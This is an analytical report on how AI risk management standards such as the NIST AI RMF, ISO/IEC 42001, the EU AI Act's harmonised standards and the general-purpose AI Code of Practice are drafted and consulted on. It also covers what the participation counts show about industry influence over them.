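# How AI risk management standards are set, and whether they become the benchmark for best practice

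## The documents and bodies that set AI risk management standards

AI risk management means identifying the harm an AI system could do, judging how likely and how serious that harm is, and deciding what to do about it. Few laws specify how companies should do this. Government agencies and standards bodies have instead published reference documents, most of them voluntary, after collecting input from companies, academics and civil society groups. The two best known are the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year.

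Many lawyers and officials believe these documents have become the benchmark for what a careful organisation does. If they are right, people judge companies by the documents even though no law requires companies to follow them. That would give the people who draft them a good deal of power.

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out a common way of doing something. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Familiar standards concern physical things, such as screw threads, so that one factory's bolt fits another's nut. Standards for managing AI risk mostly describe how an organisation should run its own affairs, which makes it much harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone follows them.

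### Four kinds of document

The AI RMF is an agency framework, meaning that a government body writes it and decides the final text. Congress told NIST to produce one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST gathered input through a formal request for information, three workshops, many small meetings, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Anyone could send comments. NIST is not a regulator and does not certify organisations that follow the framework. Nexurion's *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, a vendor's page, calls the framework "non-certifiable by design" and pairs it with ISO/IEC 42001 for clients who want a certificate.

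The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which are independent of any one government, jointly publish international AI standards. Each country takes part through its national standards body, and experts who want to influence the text join that body's committee. The countries then vote on the text. Whether an organisation can be certified against a standard depends on the standard's wording. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an auditor can check one by one, and an organisation that meets them receives a certificate from an independent certification company. ISO/IEC 23894 offers only guidelines for AI risk management, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

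A harmonised standard is a European standard that supports an EU law. The European Commission starts the process with a formal request. For the AI Act, it asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from industry, academia and civil society apply to join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission's influence comes from writing the request and later deciding whether to cite the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Citation gives providers who follow the standard a presumption of conformity, which means an authority has to prove that they nonetheless broke the law. Conformity is assessed for a product rather than a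 company. The provider of a high-risk AI system checks the system itself or, in some cases, brings in an outside assessor.

A code of practice is quicker to produce than a harmonised standard and carries less legal weight. The EU's Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose AI models (models with many uses, like those behind chatbots) appeared in July 2025, while the European Commission did not expect the first harmonised standards until 2026. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from model providers, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission endorsed it. Companies can sign the code but cannot get a certificate for it. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act, but the Commission says only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

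### What the AI RMF contains

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. It lists seven qualities of a trustworthy AI system. The system should work accurately and consistently, be safe, withstand attacks and failures, protect privacy, and treat people fairly. The organisations behind it should be open about it and accountable for what it does, and people should be able to understand why it produced a given output. The framework's Core divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

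A hospital might want software to flag patients who may be developing sepsis. Under *govern*, the hospital decides who is responsible, trains its staff and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Under *map*, it records what the tool is for and who it could harm, and makes an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Under *measure*, it tests the tool in conditions like those on the ward, before deployment and regularly afterwards. Under *manage*, it ranks the risks it found, decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and keeps a way to switch the tool off.

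Each function breaks down into categories and numbered subcategories, most of them a sentence or two long. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, gives MAP 1.5 in full as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The hospital need not work through every subcategory, because NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may select from the categories.

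Organisations that want more detail can consult an online Playbook of suggested actions. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that the profile identifies twelve risk areas and proposes more than two hundred actions, each tied to one of the four functions.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft second edition, "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. It keeps the same four functions as the first. NIST changes the first digit of a version number only for major revisions.

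In September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of AI, on the ground that it better captured what the technology can do (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has accordingly become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre evaluates models and works with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards and to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", an example of governments treating standards partly as trade policy.

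### What ISO/IEC 42001 contains

ISO/IEC 42001 covers much of the same ground in the form of a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct some part of its work. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026) contrasts the standard's controls, which concern how an organisation handles the AI life cycle, risk management and impact assessment, with technical standards that deal only with the product.

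The system works as a repeating cycle. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, then selects controls to deal with them. An annex lists controls, such as those on data quality or developers' records, and the organisation has to justify in writing any that it leaves out. Internal auditors check whether staff follow the written procedures. Management reviews their findings and corrects any problems.

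An outside auditor examines this loop before granting a certificate. A buyer who sees the certificate learns that the company has a working system for managing AI risk, but very little about how often its model makes mistakes.

### Process and outcome

Both documents consist mostly of process requirements, which tell an organisation to carry out some activity, such as testing a system or naming the person responsible for it. An outcome requirement fixes a result, for example that a sepsis tool may miss no more than one case in a hundred. The AI RMF contains no such number. NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", by which it means an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. The organisation sets its own tolerance where existing laws or sector rules do not.

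MEASURE 2.6 calls for evidence that a system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, which the organisation sets for itself under MAP 1.5. Suppose the sepsis tool misses one case in a hundred. A hospital that had decided to accept one miss in fifty cases could deploy it, while one that had decided on one in five hundred could not, though both would have followed the AI RMF. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation also draws up its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

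NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web edition of the framework's chapter on risk, says that where a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. This is stronger language than the rest of the framework uses and comes closer to a limit, but it gives no threshold, and the company that wants to release the system also judges whether the risk is catastrophic.

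*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) treats it as a basic failing that an organisation can comply fully with the AI RMF and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid, whereas aviation regulators issue airworthiness certificates. The description is right, but the criticism is a little hard on NIST. An airworthiness certificate rests on agreed ways of measuring whether an aircraft is safe. When NIST wrote the AI RMF, it reported that there was no consensus on robust methods for measuring AI risk, so a numerical limit would have had no sound basis. NIST also considers acceptable risk to be highly dependent on the use, and a film recommender and a sepsis alarm should not be held to the same error rate.

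A judge could not learn from the AI RMF how much risk was reasonable, because it leaves that decision to organisations, which "should define reasonable risk tolerance". The judge could use the framework to assess whether a company had looked for risks and kept to its own limits, but would need other means to decide whether those limits were adequate. European harmonised standards may be more help here, because the Commission's request includes accuracy and robustness specifications for the AI system itself.

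### Three claims about precedent

Calling a document the benchmark for best practice may mean that courts and regulators judge conduct by it, that organisations change what they do because of it, or that later rules copy it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a legislature can cite a framework that few companies follow, and companies can follow one to please their customers even if no court has considered it.

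The claim about courts and regulators has the clearest test. The best evidence for it would be a ruling in which a judge finds a company careless because it skipped something in the AI RMF, or clears a company because it did what the AI RMF recommends. The judge would be using the AI RMF to set the standard of care, the conduct that a court expects of a reasonable company. An enforcement order that measured a firm against the AI RMF would also support the claim. A law firm's prediction that courts will do this is much weaker evidence. The claim would be weakened if judges who knew of the AI RMF gave it little weight in their rulings, or if regulators wrote their own benchmarks. The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of US national banks, has given its examiners a framework with sixteen components for evaluating banks' use of SI, from permitted uses to internal audit. A framework like this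 supports the claim only to the extent that examiners who use it hold banks to the AI RMF or to ISO/IEC 42001.

Whether organisations change their behaviour is harder to establish. Announcements of adoption are weak evidence, since NIST lets users choose among the AI RMF's categories and almost any company with a testing team could truthfully say that it uses the framework. A certificate is better evidence because an auditor has checked something, but the company may have had the same procedures beforehand. The best evidence would be a difference in conduct, such as new tests or delayed launches, found by comparing companies before and after adoption, or adopters with similar companies that did not adopt. If adopters have only relabelled their old procedures, the claim fails, however many adopters there are.

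The obvious evidence that others have copied the document is a law, contract or later standard that cites it by name or reproduces its structure. Resemblance alone can mislead, because NIST also borrowed from earlier documents. It adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000, an older general standard on risk management, and its definition of an AI system partly from a recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A statute that resembles the AI RMF may draw on the same sources. The four functions reappear in the 2.0 draft, but that is little evidence that others copied them, because NIST wrote both documents.

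Some rule-makers have considered a document and rejected it, or repealed a rule that relied on one, which is evidence against copying. Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which defeats or reduces liability if the defendant proves it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* reports that the state repealed and replaced that act in 2026. The European Commission prefers to build on international standards where it can, but it concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead.

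## Drafting records: how agencies and committees gather and use comments

A document that competing groups have argued over and accepted has a better claim to describe good practice than one that a single office wrote alone. NIST, the international and European standards bodies, and the European Commission all invite comments on their drafts. They differ considerably in who decides the final text and in whether commenters can find out what happened to their comments.

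### The first AI RMF, 2021 to 2023

The process began on 29 July 2021 with NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), a request for information in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Before writing a draft, NIST asked the public what made AI risks hard to manage and which existing standards and methods it should draw on. NIST (2021) then extended the deadline for replies from 19 August to 15 September. From the replies and an October workshop, NIST (2021) wrote a concept paper setting out its general approach, followed by two full drafts. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists the main steps.

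| Document | Published | Written comments closed | Related workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 29 July 2021 | 15 September 2021 | 19–21 October 2021 |
| Concept paper | 13 December 2021 | 25 January 2022 | None |
| First draft | 17 March 2022 | 29 April 2022 | 29–31 March 2022 |
| Second draft | 18 August 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 18–19 October 2022 |
| AI RMF 1.0 | 26 January 2023 | | |

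Each round of written comments lasted six to seven weeks. The March 2022 workshop took place only twelve days after NIST released the draft, but people could still send written comments for another four weeks. The October 2022 workshop took place nearly three weeks after written comments closed, and NIST then had fourteen weeks to finish the text.

NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations, so some must have commented more than once. One of these was the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, which sent feedback on two drafts, according to its *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). EPIC credited NIST with widening the range of harms the framework covers, including risks to racial equity and to people affected by automated decisions.

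NIST rebuilt parts of the framework between drafts. In March 2022 it sorted the qualities of a trustworthy AI system into three classes. Accuracy and reliability were technical characteristics, privacy and safety were "socio-technical" ones, and fairness, accountability and transparency were guiding principles. In August it replaced the classes with a single list, which became the seven qualities in the final text. The change mattered because an organisation can endorse a guiding principle in a policy statement and do nothing more. Once fairness was listed with accuracy as a quality of the system, NIST could ask organisations to test for it, and MEASURE 2.11 of the final framework calls on them to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

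NIST has published the comments on its website, so readers can see who asked for such changes. It is harder to find out why NIST made some of the requested changes and not others. A US agency that writes a binding regulation generally has to respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down the regulation if the agency doesn't. NIST had no such duty because it was writing voluntary guidance. It briefly summarized the replies to its first request for comments, but beyond that, commenters had to compare successive drafts to see how it had responded.

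NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the process as "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative". The record supports "open", but "consensus-driven" is more generous, since nobody voted and NIST alone decided when there was enough agreement to publish. US government policy on standards uses "consensus" more strictly, requiring a voluntary consensus standard to come from a body with a balance of interests and an appeals procedure, among other things. The AI RMF process had no appeals procedure for organisations that disliked the final version.

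The public also saw much less of the practical guidance than of the framework. NIST (2022) released the second draft with a draft Playbook that suggested actions for only two of the four functions, *govern* and *map*. Material on *measure* and *manage* came later, and the first complete Playbook appeared on 30 March 2023, two months after the framework. Commenters on this last draft therefore had to judge the measurement provisions without seeing NIST's advice on applying them, although measurement was where NIST found the least agreement on methods.

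### The draft second edition

In its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), NIST expected to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. Before that review, the White House used its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. NIST reports this instruction in a notice above the web edition of the 2023 text.

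How much NIST has to cut depends on how broadly it reads the instruction. The framework's executive summary contains none of the three terms, but it lists the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, treats sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI, and warns that AI systems without proper controls can worsen inequitable outcomes. NIST would leave all of this in place if it read the instruction narrowly, but a broad reading might require it to rewrite the summary, and perhaps the fairness provisions that it moved up the framework in 2022.

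In March 2026 NIST (2026) told its outside advisory committee that the revised framework was still to come, and grouped it with resources meant to "advance Administration priorities". NIST opened the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 to public comment on 9 December 2026, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan. In 2022, a group such as EPIC needed only to persuade NIST's staff. Commenters can now argue about how NIST has carried out its instructions, but NIST is part of the Commerce Department and seems unlikely to restore a subject that the White House has ruled out, however many organisations ask.

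This weakens the argument that the AI RMF deserves deference because many people helped shape it. That argument has some merit for version 1.0, but for version 2.0 it holds only for the parts that NIST was free to decide.

NIST still consults widely on other subjects. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop on managing SI incidents, a category that includes attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports more than 400 attendees from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. By early November NIST had published a report on the discussion, IR 8621, which covers gaps in preparedness and the division of responsibility between companies that develop a model and those that deploy it. NIST intends to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources for model developers.

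A separate request for information, on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), drew about 400 submissions, roughly as many as all the AI RMF drafts combined. In late November 2026 the agency also asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as build a weapon. This turnout shows that organisations think NIST's documents matter, but it is weak evidence of influence, because 400 people can attend a workshop without changing the guidance that follows.

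### ISO and IEC: one vote per country

NIST is also trying to bring its practice of seeking early public comment to international standards bodies. In a pilot project on "zero drafts", which NIST described to its advisory committee, the agency publishes an outline of a possible standard, takes comments, writes a full text with outside help and then submits it to a standards body as a starting point. It has released two outlines, one on testing and evaluating AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models. NIST wants to speed up the work and broaden participation. It also lists the project under the Action Plan's aim of using the US position in standards bodies to "vigorously advocate" for rules that promote innovation. These aims are largely compatible. A committee can rewrite a complete draft but will probably keep much of it, which gives the country that supplied it an advantage.

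Within ISO and IEC, a subcommittee called SC 42, set up in 2017, writes most of the AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. Countries that commit themselves to working on its projects and voting on them are participating members. Others can join as observers. A standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A national body, or another organisation with the right to do so, proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five must name experts to do the work.
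2. The experts write a working draft. Their national bodies nominate them, but they sit in a personal capacity and need not defend a national position.
3. The subcommittee's members receive a committee draft, usually for eight to sixteen weeks, and send comments. If disagreement persists, the subcommittee can circulate another version.
4. In the enquiry, all national bodies can vote on the draft and comment on it for twelve weeks.
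5. The national bodies vote on a final draft for eight weeks. At this point they can only accept or reject it, and the committee holds any technical objections over for the next revision. If the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes, the committee can skip this vote.

Each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as the United States'. A company has no vote, so it has to persuade the other members of its national committee, and its country then has to win support from other countries.

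An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions do not count. If 30 participating members vote, 22 in favour and 8 against, the draft meets the first condition with 73 per cent in favour but fails the second, because almost 27 per cent of the votes are negative. If three observer countries also vote in favour, the negative share falls to about 24 per cent (8 of 33) and the draft passes. A draft therefore needs the support of at least three-quarters of voters when only participating members vote, and countries that took no part in the drafting can decide a close result.

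The standards bodies aim for consensus before anyone votes. They define consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. The people running the process must also have tried to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus doesn't require unanimity. The committee's leaders judge whether opposition is sustained and whether it comes from an important interest. They must address such opposition, but the opponents have no veto.

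The voting rules favour wording that nobody strongly objects to. Countries that disagree about how much risk is acceptable can still agree that an organisation should write down its own criteria, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. A numerical limit is harder to agree on, because a quarter of the votes can block it. The voting rules are not the only reason AI standards have few numerical limits, since NIST didn't need to win a vote and set none either.

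ISO and IEC handle comments more systematically than NIST does. A national body enters each comment in a table, with the clause it concerns, the objection and the preferred wording, and the committee adds its decision in the last column. The committee's working documents are for its members, so experts who took part can see how an objection was resolved, but outsiders generally cannot. Anyone who wants to know why a sentence is in the AI RMF can at least read the letters that NIST received. For ISO/IEC 42001, most people have only the finished standard, which they usually have to buy.

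### JTC 21 and the missed deadline

European standards pass through similar stages. The European Commission requested the AI Act standards in May 2023, in request M/593, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025.

A German software company that wants to change a draft joins the committee at DIN, Germany's national standards body, which follows the work of JTC 21. Such a group is known as a mirror committee. It settles the national position, nominates experts and sends comments. Some European associations take part directly. EU law gives a role to organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests, which standards officials call Annex III organisations after the part of the law that describes them. They can attend and comment but have no vote. (Who fills the other seats is a subject for the discussion of industry capture.)

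After a working group finishes a draft, the national bodies comment and vote on it in a public enquiry. The committee normally revises the text in response and puts it to a Formal Vote. CEN and CENELEC, unlike ISO, take population into account when they count votes, so a large country's vote counts for more than a small one's.

JTC 21 missed the 2025 deadline. Part of the reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act, so the committee had to write new standards on the central subjects, among them prEN 18286 on quality management and prEN 18228 on risk management. (The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

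At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what the two bodies called an exceptional package of measures, meant to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". If a draft did well in the public enquiry, it would be published without a Formal Vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

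This is a considerable loss for experts outside the small group. Working groups ordinarily write a draft and argue about its wording over many meetings. Under the package, their members saw the six texts when others had nearly finished them. The change to the enquiry may matter even more. A national committee that likes most of the risk management standard but finds one clause unworkable can ordinarily vote in favour, explain the problem and expect JTC 21 to consider a correction before the Formal Vote. Under the October rules, it must either vote against the whole standard or accept the clause until a second version appears. Companies would meanwhile be following the first version, which would give them a presumption of conformity once the Commission had cited it.

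CEN and CENELEC replied to concerns about openness that JTC 21 had the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation, that every draft would still go to public enquiry, and that the measures were temporary. They also promised that JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication. These points are fair, and a small group of people who know the drafts is a sensible way to finish late work, but the reply does not answer the objection about the enquiry. All interested parties can still comment, as the two bodies insist, but if the vote is positive, their comments cannot change the text that companies will first have to use.

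Waiting also had a drawback. The AI Act's main obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, before the EU postponed them. Without standards, each provider would have had to work out for itself what the law required. Even the accelerated timetable for the standards aimed for the last quarter of 2026, after that original date.

The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the first of the new AI Act standards to reach public enquiry, which opened on 30 October 2025, two weeks after the boards' meeting. The risk management draft, prEN 18228, was further behind. The shortened procedure has its most serious consequences for prEN 18228, because that draft bears more directly on whether European standards will settle what counts as acceptable risk.

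### The Code of Practice

The AI Act called for the code of practice on general-purpose AI models to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law came into force. No standards committee could have met that deadline, and the code was published ten weeks late, on 10 July.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, consulted the public in the summer of 2024 and received almost 430 submissions. Nearly a thousand people attended the opening meeting on 30 September. The office then appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with the most capable models. Of these, one worked on identifying and assessing risks, another on technical measures to reduce them, and the third on governance within companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the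 group on technical measures.

The chairs wrote the code's text, and nobody voted on it. Participants could speak at working group meetings and send written comments, and model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. At the end, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether the code was adequate.

The speed was most evident in the comment periods. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, published on 14 November 2024, just under four weeks for the second, published on 19 December, and less than three weeks for the third, published on 11 March 2025. Much of the second period fell over Christmas. NIST had allowed at least six weeks in every round. A large company can assign several lawyers to a draft for two weeks, while a small charity may have one person who also has other work. Short deadlines therefore favour better-staffed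 organisations, even if anyone can comment and the chairs read every submission with equal care.

The chairs introduced each draft with a note explaining their approach, and in the first draft they marked questions they wanted help with. This gave participants a better idea of the drafters' reasoning than NIST's commenters had. But participants could not look up a particular suggestion and find the decision on it, as they could have in an ISO comment table.

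The treatment of discrimination shows how much a provision could change between drafts. In the first draft, the chairs listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Systemic risks were the severe and widespread harms that providers of the most capable models would have to assess. Discrimination stayed on the list in the second draft, but in the third the chairs moved it from this compulsory list to a set of further risks that providers might consider. Civil society groups objected that the protection of fundamental rights was becoming optional.

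A reasonable argument for the change is that whether a model discriminates depends heavily on what people use it for, and the company that builds a general-purpose model cannot test every recruitment tool or loan service that others will build on it. Whether a model helps with biological weapons is easier to test on the model itself. The opposing argument is that a bias in one widely used model can reach thousands of such services at once, and only the developer can correct it at the source.

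The final text of the code partly returned to the earlier position. It lists four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, but providers must also look for other systemic risks that their models could pose, considering risks to fundamental rights as they do so. Providers therefore have to consider discrimination, but they have more room to conclude that their models pose no systemic risk of that kind.

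The successive drafts show that the list was narrowed and then partly restored, but not which comments caused either change. Model providers wanted a shorter list than civil society groups did. The final text is consistent with pressure from both, but also with the chairs changing their own minds.

### The White House's unpublished framework

In the summer of 2026 the US government wrote another voluntary document on AI risk and kept it from the public. An executive order of 2 June gave the administration 60 days to produce a framework under which developers could let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that this is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

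Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of its AI framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. In early August, an official told Axios that the framework had been "complete by the deadline" and that the administration was talking to many more companies about next steps. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

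Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended a meeting in Washington on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the meeting as a review of the framework's current draft and wrote that it was unclear whether the text was final. If the administration was still revising the framework, these companies had a chance to influence it that no university or advocacy group is known to have had.

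The June order outlines the framework, which Axios reported is supposed to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders while the government has access to a model. The framework should also identify the "trusted partners" who will get early access. The order classifies both the tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and the threshold for coverage. Officials will share the threshold only with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

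Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn from the threshold which capabilities worry US officials most. Companies are also unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without firm promises of confidentiality. Under agreements that NIST described in March 2026, companies already gave its AI centre privileged access to models before and after release, and the parties could share results confidentially.

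None of these reasons requires keeping the whole framework private. The order does not classify the framework itself, and the White House could have published the timetable, the confidentiality duties and the criteria for choosing trusted partners while withholding the tests. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is true but gives no reason for withholding them. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

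A developer not included in the discussions may not know whether its next model will cross the threshold, and so whether to plan for up to 30 days of government access before launch. Axios reported that even the larger companies wanted early clarity on this point.

Companies also had reason to doubt how voluntary the arrangement would be. In June, as Forlini recounts, the government had effectively taken Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available again. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. A company that saw this may take part in a voluntary review because it fears what could follow a refusal. The framework could then govern what leading developers do without becoming a benchmark for other companies, since a court could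 hardly blame a company for failing to follow a framework it had never seen.

On 29 September the administration presented an executive order and an accord with the AI industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

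## Counts of participants and the evidence on industry capture

Anyone could write to NIST about the AI RMF, but working on a standards committee takes years, and the committees publish little about who takes part. Researchers and campaigners have tried to count the participants, mainly to test for capture, which means steering a rule-making process towards the interests of those it is meant to govern.

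### Who takes part

The most detailed count of JTC 21's participants is in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, had no official list to work from. Its researchers gathered 143 names by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, adding others whom colleagues' posts described as members, and finding a few more through conference profiles. They also counted the members of three national committees that publish their membership.

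| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

More than half of JTC 21's corporate members worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one person on the committee. US companies supplied nearly a quarter of the corporate members and tended to send several each. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees on the committee. The Dutch committee had more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

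The JTC 21 sample is large but incomplete. The Commission told the researchers that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number above 300. If there were 200, the share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere between 39 and 68 per cent, depending on who the missing 57 people were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who lists their membership online, but consultants may have more reason to do so than civil servants, because advertising a seat on JTC 21 can win them clients.

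European Commission officials acknowledged in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority. But a year later the Commission reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025.

The two results may describe much the same committee. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies as industry, together 55 per cent of its sample. If the questionnaire let self-employed consultants call themselves independent, some of those 24 would have been counted as independent instead. If all of them were, the industry share of the sample would fall to 38 per cent. The right label depends on who pays the consultants, and they do not have to declare their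 clients. The Commission's figure is harder to check than the one it was meant to correct, because the Commission did not give the response rate and the results are on a platform that only committee members and a few officials can open.

Even less is known about SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. ISO's website lists the member countries, but the list does not show how many experts each one sends or who employs them. The latest figures that Corporate Europe Observatory could find on participants in ISO work came from 2004, when industry and consultants made up half, academics less than a tenth and NGOs 3 per cent. As of January 2025, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and the leaders of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. Participants in both committees told the researchers that JTC 21 was more diverse than SC 42.

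Public consultations attract a broader mix of participants. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) sorted the comments on a NIST request for information about generative AI by type of sender. Individuals and civil society groups sent the most. Companies also sent many, and small firms often used theirs to advertise products. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that when Australia's government asked for comments on AI, 36 per cent came from individuals, 24 per cent from firms and 14 per cent from non-profits. It also found that the mix in three countries varied with how each government had publicised its call. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and industry, academia and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the comments.

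None of these counts covers the letters on drafts of the AI RMF, although NIST has published them and somebody could sort them the same way. The counts probably differ between consultations and committees because a small charity can write one letter in a few days but can seldom spare an employee for several years of meetings.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint was about the Commission's supervision of them.

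Corporate Europe Observatory based its argument on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The organisation reasoned that the public should also be able to see who writes them. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which would mean publishing members' affiliations, making consultants name their clients, releasing minutes and working documents, and improving the balance of interests.

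Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked thirteen questions. The Commission had said in its January reply that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She wrote that this was difficult to reconcile with the case law, because the court requires the Commission to monitor the bodies' work in detail.

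In its answer of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that duty. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and a year earlier about a dozen had reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act. But it resisted most of what the complainant wanted. It argued that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also thought the rules for expert groups were unsuitable, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems.

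That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but a much weaker one against disclosing them, because a Microsoft engineer can name her employer and stay on the committee. According to the Commission, the committee's platform records only which national body appointed each expert, so even the officials who supervise the work cannot look up the experts' employers.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote again, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She recognised the efforts to include more groups but considered the transparency questions unresolved, and asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

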